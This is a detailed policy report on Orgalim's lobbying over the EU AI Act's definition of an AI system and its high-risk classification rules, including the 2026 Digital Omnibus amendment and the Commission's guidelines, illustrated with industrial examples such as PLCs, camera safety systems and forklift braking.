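# Orgalim's positions on the AI Act's high-risk classification and AI system definition

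## Who Orgalim is and how the AI Act decides what is high-risk

Orgalim is the Brussels trade association of Europe's technology industries, which cover mechanical and electrical engineering, electronics, ICT and metal technology. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its detailed requirements apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, so a manufacturer's obligations depend largely on whether its product falls into that class. Since the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021, Orgalim has argued that it defines AI too broadly and treats too much industrial AI as high-risk. Lawmakers reworked both the definition and the high-risk rules before they adopted the Act. They returned to the high-risk rules in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*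 (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and called the 2026 amendment here.

### Whom Orgalim represents

On the day the AI Act was proposed, Orgalim reported in *European Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that it had 46 member associations, representing more than 770,000 companies and 11 million employees. In *Advocating for a competitive high-tech manufacturing base in Europe*, it now reports 11.9 million direct employees, an annual turnover of €2,972 billion and one-third of the EU's manufactured exports.

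These figures are Orgalim's own and cover whole industries. Hardly any of the companies belong to Orgalim directly. Its member list (2025) has twelve, including ABB, Siemens, Amazon and Microsoft. The rest are represented by national associations, such as VDMA for German machine builders and Agoria for Belgian technology firms, or by European associations for single branches, such as construction equipment, farm machinery and materials handling. Only the national associations, currently 28, vote in the General Assembly, according to Orgalim's membership page. Specialists from the membership develop policy positions in working groups, according to Orgalim's *Governance*. Amazon and Microsoft may well have influence there, but the national associations of machine and equipment makers formally decide the positions, and the papers on the AI Act read as if written from those manufacturers' point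 of view.

These companies care about the AI Act because they already build AI into machines. Orgalim's (2022) amendments paper, which contains most of the wording it proposed to lawmakers, begins by listing such uses: AI steers self-driving machinery, predicts when parts need maintenance, saves energy and adapts production to customer demand. EU safety law covered those machines long before anyone proposed an AI Act. A second law on the same machine can add another set of requirements and documents, and Orgalim complained that the drafters had overlooked how many products were in this position.

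### What it wanted at the start

Orgalim's first preference was to have no AI law. In September 2020 the Commission was consulting on several options, and Orgalim backed "soft law", meaning non-binding measures to encourage industry-led action, in *Digital transformation* (2020). It wanted policymakers to review existing regulation and state precisely where the gaps were before choosing a tool.

Orgalim's reason was that, for manufacturing, AI is "not a product, but a technology embedded in products". A driverless car and a smart toothbrush may both contain AI, but their hazards are those of a car and a toothbrush, so a regulator should look at the application. Orgalim expected only a minority of industrial applications to be high-risk, and it asked for clear criteria, including the degree of autonomy, to keep harmless automation out of that category. The argument works best where a product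 law already deals with the hazard, and less well for standalone software, which includes one of Orgalim's own examples, an expert system for medical diagnosis that is not part of any device.

The Commission proposed a binding regulation on 21 April 2021, and Orgalim responded the same day. It accepted grading the rules by risk but wanted firmer legal guarantees that industrial AI would not count as high-risk. Taken literally, this goes further than its position seven months earlier, when it accepted that a minority of industrial uses could be high-risk. Orgalim softened the demand somewhat in the next sentence, where it asked for the line to be drawn with industry and adjusted when necessary. It is not clear whether it meant a blanket exemption or was stating an aim in press-release language. In the same statement, Orgalim briefly raised its other main concerns: an uncertain definition of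 AI, a drift towards third-party certification, and the need for consistency with a new machinery regulation that the Commission had proposed that day.

### How a machine gets to market

The high-risk rules rely heavily on older product law. EU product laws once contained their own technical specifications, so lawmakers had to amend the laws whenever the technology changed. Since the mid-1980s, the laws have set essential requirements and "harmonised standards" have supplied the technical detail, as Orgalim recounts in *The EU's rules for industrial products are under review* (2026). The New Legislative Framework (NLF) of 2008 turned this approach into a common model, with shared definitions, rules for the bodies that test products, and the CE mark. In *New legislative framework*, the Commission lists thirty laws that follow this model, including the AI Act and laws on toys, lifts, medical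 devices and machinery. The EU thus regulates AI systems much as it regulates products, a framing that Orgalim had resisted in 2020.

For example, a factory robot might work in a cell with an AI camera system that slows or stops it when a person steps inside. The manufacturer of the cell starts from the essential health and safety requirements of machinery law (Directive 2006/42/EC until 20 January 2027, and Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 after that). It analyses the risks, designs the cell to address them, usually using harmonised standards, and keeps technical documentation for the authorities. The machine then goes through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law. The manufacturer either does this assessment itself and declares on its own responsibility that the machine conforms, or has an independent "notified body" examine the product before it goes on sale, which the law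 calls third-party assessment. Either way, the cell gets a CE mark. Orgalim describes self-declaration as the rule for most products and third-party certification as the requirement for higher-risk ones.

### The product route

Article 6 of the AI Act contains two separate ways for an AI system to become high-risk. The first, in Article 6(1), runs through product law and is the one that matters most to machine builders. It has two conditions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, and both must hold:

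1. The AI system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, and one of the EU product laws on the Act's list covers that product.
2. Under that product law, the product must undergo third-party conformity assessment.

The camera system in the robot cell meets the first condition. Its purpose is to prevent injury, and the Commission uses almost exactly this case as an example of a safety function in *High-risk AI in regulated products*. It makes no difference whether the cell's manufacturer developed the camera system or bought it from a supplier who sells it separately. Software in the same cell that only tunes energy use would fail the first condition, provided that a fault in it could not hurt anyone. (Where "safety component" begins and ends became one of the main disputes.)

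The second condition depends entirely on machinery law. The camera system is high-risk if that law requires a notified body to examine the cell. If the law unconditionally allows every manufacturer to assess such a cell itself, the camera system is not high-risk by this route, even though a worker's safety may depend on it. Some product laws allow self-assessment only to manufacturers who apply harmonised standards, and there the AI can be high-risk even when the manufacturer uses that option. The AI Act therefore uses each product law's risk threshold here instead of setting its own, so whenever lawmakers extend third-party assessment in a product law, they also enlarge the AI Act's high-risk class. This probably explains why Orgalim treated certification and classification as parts of one problem.

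The 2026 amendment clarifies the second condition in two ways. One is a new Article 6(1c), which removes products from the product route if they need third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as possible interference with radio signals.

The other clarification concerns product laws that let manufacturers choose between going to a notified body and doing the assessment in-house, provided they apply harmonised standards in full. A manufacturer could have read Article 6(1) as removing the in-house option for any product containing high-risk AI. Under the amended Article 43(3), the AI remains high-risk and the option stays open, but only to manufacturers who have also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. By October 2026 the standards bodies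 had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. If the other standards are still missing when the rules start to apply, the in-house option will be largely unavailable in practice.

The list of product laws has two sections. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but apply to those in Section B only through the product's own law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, after a long dispute in which Orgalim took part. Article 6(1) is still the test for whether the robot cell is high-risk, but the manufacturer's resulting duties will be set out in machinery law.

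### The use-case route

The second route is Article 6(2), under which an AI system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, whether or not any product law applies. The Annex III list includes hiring and critical infrastructure. This route can apply to manufacturers as employers, when they use software to select applicants, and will apply to some as suppliers, since Orgalim's industries also make components for power grids.

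This route has an exit. An AI system with a listed use escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and Article 6(3) names four situations in which that can be so:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
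- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that only converts applicants' CVs into a common format might qualify on the first ground, but one that profiles people never qualifies. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

The Article 6(3) exception applies only to the use-case route. A machine builder whose AI meets both conditions of the product route cannot avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the system does only a narrow task or poses little risk in practice. The wording of those two conditions therefore mattered even more to Orgalim's members.

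By either route, the main burden falls on the "provider". The amended law, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document and log how it works, and make it transparent, robust and open to human oversight. The provider must also run a quality management system, put the AI system through conformity assessment before sale and monitor it afterwards.

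### The successive texts and their dates

Like other EU laws of its kind, the AI Act started as a Commission proposal. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament each settled a position on it and then negotiated a common text.

| Text | Date | Where the product laws are | Where the high-risk uses are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | Annex II | Annex III |
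| Council general approach | 6 December 2022 | Annex II | Annex III |
| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | Annex II | Annex III |
| 2024 Act | In force 1 August 2024 | Annex I | Annex III |
| 2026 amendment | In force 27 July 2026 | Annex I | Annex III |

Annex I changed between the 2021 proposal and the final Act. In the proposal, it listed programming techniques that counted as AI. The final Act has no such list, and its Annex I contains the product laws that were in Annex II, such as those on toys and lifts. When Orgalim asked in March 2022 for the deletion of points (b) and (c) of Annex I, it meant two groups of programming techniques. Orgalim also drafted many of its requests in response to a partial compromise text that the Council had circulated on 29 November 2021, a year before the general approach, so some of the "Council" wording it supported or corrected is not what the governments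 finally adopted.

Sources also differ on when lawmakers adopted the 2026 amendment. The European Parliament timeline gives the date as 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, the authoritative record, lists Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, and the regulation itself is dated 8 July.

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the use-case route and a year later for the product route, but the 2026 amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on Article 6, which were still a draft when Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) announced them on 29 May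 in *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

Manufacturers who build in series can also keep selling existing models without meeting the new requirements. At least one unit of the type and model must be lawfully on the market before the relevant date, and later units must be identical. The exemption ends when the manufacturer significantly changes the design.

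## Which software counts as AI

Both routes to high-risk classification apply only to an "AI system". Software outside that definition is subject only to machinery law, however dangerous its failure would be. The definition therefore determines whether the AI Act covers conventional control software that machine builders have used for decades.

Suppose the robot cell described earlier has two safety devices. One is a light curtain connected to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. An engineer wrote its program, which stops the robot whenever something interrupts a beam. The other is the camera system, whose supplier trained a neural network on labelled images to recognise people. Before delivery, the supplier froze the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the system no longer learns.

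### The 2021 definition and its techniques list

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered software that could pursue human-defined objectives by generating outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence its surroundings. Nearly all software does something of the kind, so the real limit was a further condition: the developers had to have used at least one technique from Annex I. That list had three groups:

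- (a) machine learning, including deep learning;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as deductive engines, symbolic reasoning and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human experts);
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The camera system is clearly AI under this definition. The PLC is harder to classify because its program consists of logic in the everyday sense but has no engine that draws conclusions from a store of knowledge. A regulator could have read "logic-based" to include or exclude it. The Commission could also have used Article 4 to add techniques with similar characteristics to the list later.

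### What Orgalim asked for in 2022

Orgalim wanted to delete groups (b) and (c), which would have left only machine learning. It argued that keeping them would make it impossible to tell AI from conventional data analysis tools, and gave PLCs in machine safety and software that schedules hospital appointments as examples. It added that expert systems had been in use since the 1960s and had not generated "risks and biases".

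The PLC is a good example, but the historical claim is weak. Orgalim gave no evidence for it, and in *What's in a Name?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Renda and Engler (2023) point to demonstrated racial and gender bias in computer programs as far back as the 1970s. Bias is hardly a concern with a light curtain, but the deletion would have applied to all software, including programs that use hand-written rules to sort job applicants.

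Orgalim preferred the definition in the Council's draft of 29 November 2021. That draft replaced "software" with "system" and described an AI system as one that receives data, infers how to achieve human-defined objectives, and generates outputs. The inference requirement made the test stricter, because using a listed technique was no longer enough to count as AI.

Orgalim proposed adding an "and" after the first condition to make clear that a system must meet all three. This was a small change, since the draft already had an "and" before the last one. Orgalim also proposed adding "within a given framework", without giving a reason. The phrase may come from its 2019 paper on machinery law, which described machines with AI as working only inside a perimeter set by the manufacturer. If so, the phrase describes industrial AI rather than excluding it, and it is hard to see what adding it would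 have achieved.

Orgalim objected to the word "similar" in Article 4. New techniques might work differently from the listed ones, and nobody can judge similarity without first defining AI. The Council had tried to tie updates of the list to the definition in Article 3(1), but that definition referred back to the list, so the test was circular. Orgalim proposed that a new technique should also have "hazards" similar to those of the listed techniques. This would have given manufacturers grounds to oppose the listing of a harmless technique, but the test would still have been circular.

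These requests do not fit well with Orgalim's earlier definition of AI. In its comments on the Machinery Directive, Orgalim (2019) described AI as computer systems, based on human-designed algorithms, that process data from their environment "according to a set of instructions" and determine the best steps for a complex task. Such systems "can also adapt" by analysing the effects of their earlier actions, but the definition does not require them to learn. An expert system would easily qualify, and an elaborate PLC program might too, depending on what counts as a complex task.

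In 2019 Orgalim was arguing that existing machinery law was adequate for AI, and a wide definition of AI supported its claim that manufacturers had used the technology safely for decades. By 2022 a wide definition meant new obligations, which probably explains the shift in Orgalim's position better than any change of mind about the technology.

### The "evolving behaviour" condition

Orgalim also tried to protect conventional software through Article 6(1). It proposed that a system could be high-risk by the product route only if it "has an evolving behaviour". Software without such behaviour could still count as AI, but it would not be high-risk by that route. Orgalim said it wanted to exclude "traditional deterministic systems that do not change their behaviour based on input data".

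Orgalim presumably meant that the rule connecting inputs to outputs stays the same. Read literally, its reason would exclude almost nothing, since every control system responds to its input, as when the PLC stops the robot because a sensor reading changed. The PLC computes *y = h(x)*, where *x* is the sensor reading, *y* the command and *h* the engineer's program. The camera system computes *y = f(x, w)*, where *w* stands for the weights. Once the supplier has frozen *w*, this too is a fixed function of the input, so the same image will produce the same answer next year unless the designers have added some randomness. In this sense, behaviour evolves only if the system keeps changing *w* while in use.

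The condition would therefore have excluded both the camera system and the PLC, far more than the word "traditional" suggests. Manufacturers could also have claimed the exclusion for some systems that keep learning, because Orgalim had written in 2019 that adaptive algorithms "do not change the behaviour or the intended use of the machine". Orgalim did not define "evolving behaviour", which resembles the Machinery Regulation's category of self-evolving safety components. A broad reading could cover behaviour that a system acquired in training, but the phrase would then no longer contrast with "deterministic".

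It makes sense to treat continued learning separately, because customers get a frozen model exactly as the notified body tested it, while a model that keeps learning may drift from its assessment. But freezing a model does not make it easy to check. The engineer can trace every PLC stop to a line of code and try all combinations of a few inputs, whereas nobody can test a network on every possible camera image. If the network misses people in unusual clothing, it will keep missing them as long as its weights stay the same.

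### What lawmakers wrote instead

The governments shared Orgalim's complaint about conventional software but only partly addressed it. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains that the general approach limited AI to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. This removed statistical methods as a separate group but kept expert systems. The general approach also deleted the list of techniques and moved the explanation of both families into recitals, the explanatory preamble of an EU law. The Commission kept a power to specify and update techniques within those two families.

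The Council text also required "elements of autonomy", which replaced "a certain level" of autonomy in an earlier draft. Renda and Engler thought this might narrow the definition further, to models capable of adaptive decision-making. If so, the Council's definition would have been fairly close to Orgalim's criterion of evolving behaviour.

The European Parliament (2023) defined AI more broadly, as a machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy that can generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives, and so influence its environment. The definition named no techniques and did not require inference. The PLC fits it, since it runs without human intervention and its outputs stop a physical robot. Only a recital suggested otherwise, by calling for a distinction between AI and simpler software on the basis of learning, reasoning or modelling.

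In another recital, Parliament aimed the law "in particular" at systems that can evolve after deployment, which was close to Orgalim's concern. But it added that simpler techniques, such as knowledge-based approaches and decision trees, could also leave legal gaps, especially when combined with machine learning.

The 2024 Act combines parts of both texts. Article 3(1), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, keeps Parliament's references to a machine-based system and varying autonomy. It restores the Council's test that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It also says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference.

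| Text | Main test | PLC with light curtain | Trained camera system, weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Software made with a listed technique | Arguable | AI |
| Council draft, November 2021 | Receives, infers and generates, using a listed technique | Doubtful, because it must also infer | AI |
| Orgalim's request, 2022 | The same, with machine learning only | Not AI | AI, but not high-risk by the product route |
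| Council general approach, 2022 | Infers, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | Probably not AI | AI |
| Parliament position, 2023 | Operates with some autonomy and generates outputs | AI under the article, but a recital points the other way | AI |
| 2024 Act | Infers how to generate outputs | Not AI, given recital 12 | AI |

Orgalim got much of what it wanted for programmable logic controllers. The Act's definition drops the list of techniques, uses inference as the test, and excludes systems based purely on human-written rules. The dispute over "similar" techniques has also lapsed, because the Commission has no power to extend the definition by delegated act. It is unclear how much of this Orgalim achieved, since the Council was already trying to separate AI from classical software and Parliament wanted a definition close to those of international organisations.

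Lawmakers did not exclude logic-based systems from the definition, as Orgalim had asked. An expert system that diagnoses faults in the robot can still be AI, even though people wrote all its rules. One way to reconcile this with recital 12 is to distinguish a program whose author specified every operation from one that chains rules together to reach conclusions nobody wrote down. That reading is sensible, but the recital does not spell it out. Lawmakers also did not adopt the evolving-behaviour condition. The definition says an AI system "may" show adaptiveness, so freezing the camera system's weights does not affect whether it counts as AI.

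### The case for a broad definition

Renda and Engler opposed any narrowing of the definition. They argued that a linear regression is as opaque as a neural network to a person rejected by an undisclosed algorithm. They also expected a narrow definition to distort engineering choices, since developers might pick a weaker technique to avoid the law. Providers that combine machine learning with expert systems would have to work out which parts the Act covered. If a new technique appeared, lawmakers might need years to amend a narrow definition, whereas the Commission could have updated the 2021 list much faster.

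Their most awkward point for Orgalim is that, once trained, a machine-learning model is often hard to distinguish from rule-based code. Developers could translate the model into step-by-step instructions and present it as conventional software. A decision tree, for example, converts easily into if-then statements. The Act's final wording partly closes this loophole, because rules that a computer derived from data are not rules "defined solely by natural persons", whatever form they later take.

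Renda and Engler respond to the fear of over-regulation by arguing that software does not face obligations just because it counts as AI. The Commission expected fewer than 10 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. This is less reassuring for machine builders, because where machinery law requires a notified body to assess a machine, classifying its safety PLC as AI would have made the PLC high-risk automatically. Excluding the PLC would remove little protection, since machinery law covers it anyway. Orgalim's case for excluding PLCs is therefore strong, but it does not justify excluding all logic-based software in every field.

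Renda and Engler suggested pairing a broad definition with more specific guidance. An EU AI Office would work with each sector's regulators to decide which techniques and applications are high-risk in that sector. This approach might have suited Orgalim's members, because they often ask for rules that fit their products.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, also argued for a broad definition of AI. Bryson (2022) published her essay in *Wired* on 2 March, a week before the date of Orgalim's amendments. According to Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she warned that limiting AI to "complex" machine learning could leave systems without oversight. She wanted a simple definition, broad but not the widest possible, that would encourage clear and maintainable AI. The final compromise seems not to have troubled her much, since Bryson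 (2025) calls the Act a "rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation*.

### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025, and the formal text is dated 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, a system must be able to infer to count as AI, but it does not have to learn on its own after deployment. The Commission gives trained image classifiers as examples of AI, which confirms that the camera system counts as AI.

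It also describes four kinds of software that can fall outside the definition because they infer only in a narrow way or not at all:

- methods that improve or speed up established mathematical optimisation, including linear and logistic regression and some machine learning that approximates parts of a physics simulation;
- basic data processing, such as database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards;
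- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by preset rules;
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

The Commission does not mention PLCs, but a controller with a fixed, human-written program fits its account of basic data processing. It is less clear whether Orgalim's other example, hospital scheduling software, is excluded. The guidelines place search and optimisation methods, which were in group (c) of the old list, among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI, but they exclude some systems that speed up established optimisation methods.

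The Commission's reasoning sometimes resembles Orgalim's. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. But it does not apply this reasoning to expert systems, and it names early medical diagnosis programs as prominent examples of AI. Later in the same document, it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from those it counts as AI.

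Lawyers have criticised the guidelines for inconsistencies of this kind. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the examples follow no obvious logic and the Commission has magnified recital 12's contradiction over human-written rules. The blog adds that lenders and insurers commonly use regression to score credit risk and price policies, so the exclusion could exempt many systems that would otherwise be high-risk. The law firm Linklaters complains in *EU* that the guidelines "muddy the waters further". Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (2025) compares deciding what counts as AI to putting a number on Bob Dylan's question about how many roads a man must walk down.

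Data Protection Report advises companies to look first at what a tool does, and to argue about whether it meets the definition of AI only if its use could be high-risk or subject to transparency duties. This order matters less for a machine builder with a programmable logic controller (PLC), because the definition may be the only thing keeping the controller out of the high-risk class.

Lawmakers could have settled these doubts in the 2026 amendment but left Article 3(1) unchanged. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) does add an Annex XIV, which sorts AI systems into types so that authorities can record which ones each notified body is competent to assess. One type covers symbolic AI, expert systems, and search and optimisation, while a separate type covers systems that learn from their environment. The annex does not change the definition, but it makes Orgalim's 2022 reading,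 in which only machine learning is AI, even harder to defend.

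## Which safety components and which outputs count as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk only if it meets the conditions of the product route or the use-case route. Besides the "evolving behaviour" condition, Orgalim proposed two filters in 2022 to narrow these routes. One would have exempted AI that shares its safety task with other components, and the other AI that only makes recommendations. Lawmakers adopted neither for products, but they wrote a narrower exemption for the uses listed in Annex III. In 2026 they also clarified when a component has a safety function.

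### The "only safety component" filter

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI that a provider intended as "a safety component" of a regulated product. Orgalim wanted to change this to "the only safety component", mainly because other, non-AI components may contribute enough to the product's safety. It added that the AI might not affect safety, but this doesn't justify adding "only", because such AI was already not a safety component.

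Orgalim also disliked the term "high-risk". Under product law, a manufacturer may sell a machine only after eliminating its risks or reducing them as far as the state of the art allows, so no lawfully sold machine should pose a high risk. AI often lowers the risk further, for example by taking the operator out of the hazard zone. Both points are fair, but a system can be "high-risk" under the AI Act even if it makes a product safer overall. Regulators likewise check a car's brakes, which make driving safer, because people depend on them.

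The argument is stronger when it is based on cost. If the requirements are too expensive, a manufacturer may leave the AI out, and the operator would then remain in the hazard zone. Orgalim warned of significant burdens, especially for small firms, but gave no figures, so it is hard to say how often this would happen.

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a useful test case, a forklift with an AI system that detects imminent collisions and applies the emergency brake. When a colleague steps out in front of the forklift, the AI does not recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. The system leaves no record of why it failed, so nobody can tell whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI itself.

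Suppose the manufacturer has also fitted a conventional laser scanner, which stops the truck when any object comes within a set distance. Under Orgalim's wording, the AI is no longer the only safety component, so it is not high-risk by the product route, even if the scanner works poorly. If the wording is taken literally, a horn or a seat belt might have the same effect, and then hardly any AI in machinery would be high-risk.

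Orgalim probably meant something stricter. Elsewhere in the same paper, it proposed that AI should be high-risk if it is the only component "required for the safe functioning of the entire product". But this wording fails in the common case where a product needs more than one component to be safe. If the forklift needs both the AI and the scanner, neither is the only component required, so the AI would not count as high-risk even though people depend on it.

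A workable filter would have to depend on whether the scanner is sufficient without the AI, and somebody would have to check this. The manufacturer would do so first, in the risk assessment that machinery law already requires. A notified body might review it later, if machinery law requires one, but Orgalim did not propose that anyone outside the company confirm the classification.

The check is also harder than it looks. If the AI misses one person in 100 and the scanner misses one in 1,000, together they miss one in 100,000 only if their failures are independent. A stack of boxes that hides the colleague from both sensors would make both fail at once. A warehouse might also shorten the scanner's range because it keeps stopping the truck for pallets, and the truck would then rely mostly on the AI to detect people.

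### Recommendations that a person must act on

Orgalim's recommendation filter would have applied to both routes. AI would not have been classified as high-risk if a person had to turn its recommendation into a decision, or if it did not lead to autonomous decisions or actions by the overall system. Orgalim argued that such "non-deciding AI" "cannot be harmful on its own", and that the person has a duty not to follow a recommendation that could create a risk.

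It is true that advice does nothing until someone acts on it, but the same could be said of a medical handbook with the wrong doses. The danger depends on how likely the reader is to notice the mistake, and people tend to trust automated advice too readily, which is known as automation bias. The AI Act has addressed this bias from the start. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Orgalim's filter would have removed this safeguard from advisory systems, which Article 14 singles out as needing it most.

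The duty to reject bad advice also doesn't help when the AI gives no advice, for example when a maintenance tool fails to alert the mechanic to a worn brake.

An engineer reviewing a tool's output may catch most of its errors if they have time, separate measurements and the authority to disagree. Orgalim's wording required none of these, so a person who confirms hundreds of suggestions a day would have satisfied it. The filter would also have exempted a forklift system that sounds an alarm instead of braking, leaving the driver to react within a second or so. ETUC's view is nearly the opposite of Orgalim's. It wants responsibility for new risks to stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, not pass to the workers alongside it.

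Orgalim's filter would have had its largest effect outside machinery, because many of the systems in Annex III advise people rather than decide for them. For example, it would have exempted software that ranks job applicants, since a recruiter still chooses whom to interview. But the recruiter may never open the lowest-ranked applications.

### The exemption for uses listed in Annex III

The governments, acting in the Council, came closest to Orgalim's idea. Under the Council's general approach of December 2022, a system with a listed use was not high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the relevant action or decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. Like Orgalim, the Council looked at the role of the output in a human decision, but its test was much stricter. A recommendation that a recruiter relies on is not accessory just because the recruiter makes the final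 decision. The Council gave document management and translation for information as examples of accessory uses, and added that profiling, the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics, would not normally qualify.

Under Parliament's position of June 2023, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, or, for some infrastructure, to the environment. An advisory system could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on the risk it posed. A provider who saw no significant risk had to notify the national authority, which had three months to object. The provider risked a fine for selling a misclassified system before that deadline.

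In autumn 2023 the negotiators combined the two approaches in what became Article 6(3) of the 2024 Act. They kept Parliament's significant-risk standard and the Council's focus on how far a system influences decisions, but limited the exemption to the four situations listed earlier, such as narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. They also replaced the notice to an authority and the three-month wait with the provider's own written assessment, and turned the Council's remark about profiling into a firm rule.

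The software that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk if, as it usually does, it evaluates their personal data to predict how well they would do the job, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. A tool that corrects the language of the recruiter's finished report can be exempt. The exemption for preparatory tasks is closest to Orgalim's filter because it leaves the assessment to a person, but it covers tasks like sorting and indexing files, which are much more limited than recommending a decision.

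The European Union kept these conditions unchanged in 2026. It only reduced the information that providers must register and added that authorities should be able to request the written assessment.

### Safety components under the 2026 amendment

The product route has no equivalent exemption. The Council general approach, the Parliament position and the 2024 Act contain neither Orgalim's "only" nor its recommendation filter for products. An AI safety component can be high-risk even if the product has other safeguards and a person acts on its output, provided the product also meets the third-party assessment condition.

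The debate therefore shifted to the meaning of "safety component". Under Article 3(14) of the 2024 Act, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangered "the health and safety of persons or property". The Act did not define "safety function", and a cautious manufacturer could have read the term as covering almost anything inside a safety-critical machine.

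The 2026 amendment keeps both tests and adds a definition of "safety function". A component has one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Under recital 7, the provider determines that purpose, and installing AI in a regulated product does not by itself give the AI a safety function. Lawmakers said the old wording risked making more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. The definition largely meets Orgalim's complaint about AI that is irrelevant to safety, but does not address its complaint about AI that works alongside other safeguards.

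The amendment also inserts three paragraphs into Article 6, two of which concern safety components. Under Article 6(1a), AI does not qualify as a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, such AI does qualify if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

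Together, Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) change less than they seem to. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency has no safety function, so its status under the old definition already depended on what would happen if it failed, and Article 6(1b) keeps that test. Manufacturers mainly gain a written list of harmless purposes that they can cite.

There may be one real difference, which concerns damage to property. The definition in Article 3(14) mentions property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. If a fault in an energy-saving system could ruin a machine but not hurt anyone, Article 6(1a), read literally, exempts the system. But a court might treat the phrase in Article 6(1b) as shorthand for the longer one in Article 3(14).

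The forklift's braking system is meant to prevent collisions, so it clearly has a safety function and Article 6(1a) does not apply, even with the laser scanner. The supplier could not rely on Article 6(1a) simply by calling the product "driver comfort", because the failure test would still apply. The manufacturer could argue that a failure would endanger nobody only if the AI really had no safety purpose and the scanner reliably stopped the truck whatever the AI did. Orgalim's argument about other safeguards still has some force in that case.

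Predictive maintenance is harder to classify. A tool might use vibration and motor data to estimate when a forklift's parts will wear out. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting the work could physically harm people or property. The same software may therefore count as having a safety function in one case and not in another, depending on which parts it monitors, how the provider describes it, and whether anyone inspects the forklift's brakes independently.

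| System on the forklift | Safety purpose? | Would failure endanger people? | Safety component today? | Exempt under Orgalim's filters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI emergency brake without a scanner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a horn or seat belt counts as another safety component |
| AI emergency brake with a laser scanner | Yes | Depends on the scanner | Yes | Yes |
| Maintenance tool sold to warn of worn brakes | Yes | Yes, if mechanics rely on it | Yes | Yes, because it only recommends |
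| Maintenance tool sold to reduce downtime, alongside regular brake inspections | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Maintenance tool sold to reduce downtime by replacing brake inspections | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system with a "yes" in the fourth column must still meet the third-party assessment condition to count as high-risk. The last row shows why Article 6(1b) matters. The provider aims to save money, but a missed warning could leave the truck with worn brakes.

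### The draft guidelines and the reactions to them

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the amendment entered into force. They still quote the old Article 3(14), but their explanation of "safety function" matches recital 7 almost word for word. It is not clear which text was based on the other. Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, these will not bind the courts.

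Under the draft, manufacturers have little basis for arguing that AI is harmless because it shares a task, since supervising or controlling another safety system is itself a safety function. Orgalim's argument is stronger under the failure test, where the European Commission considers how much the AI influences a hazard and requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger.

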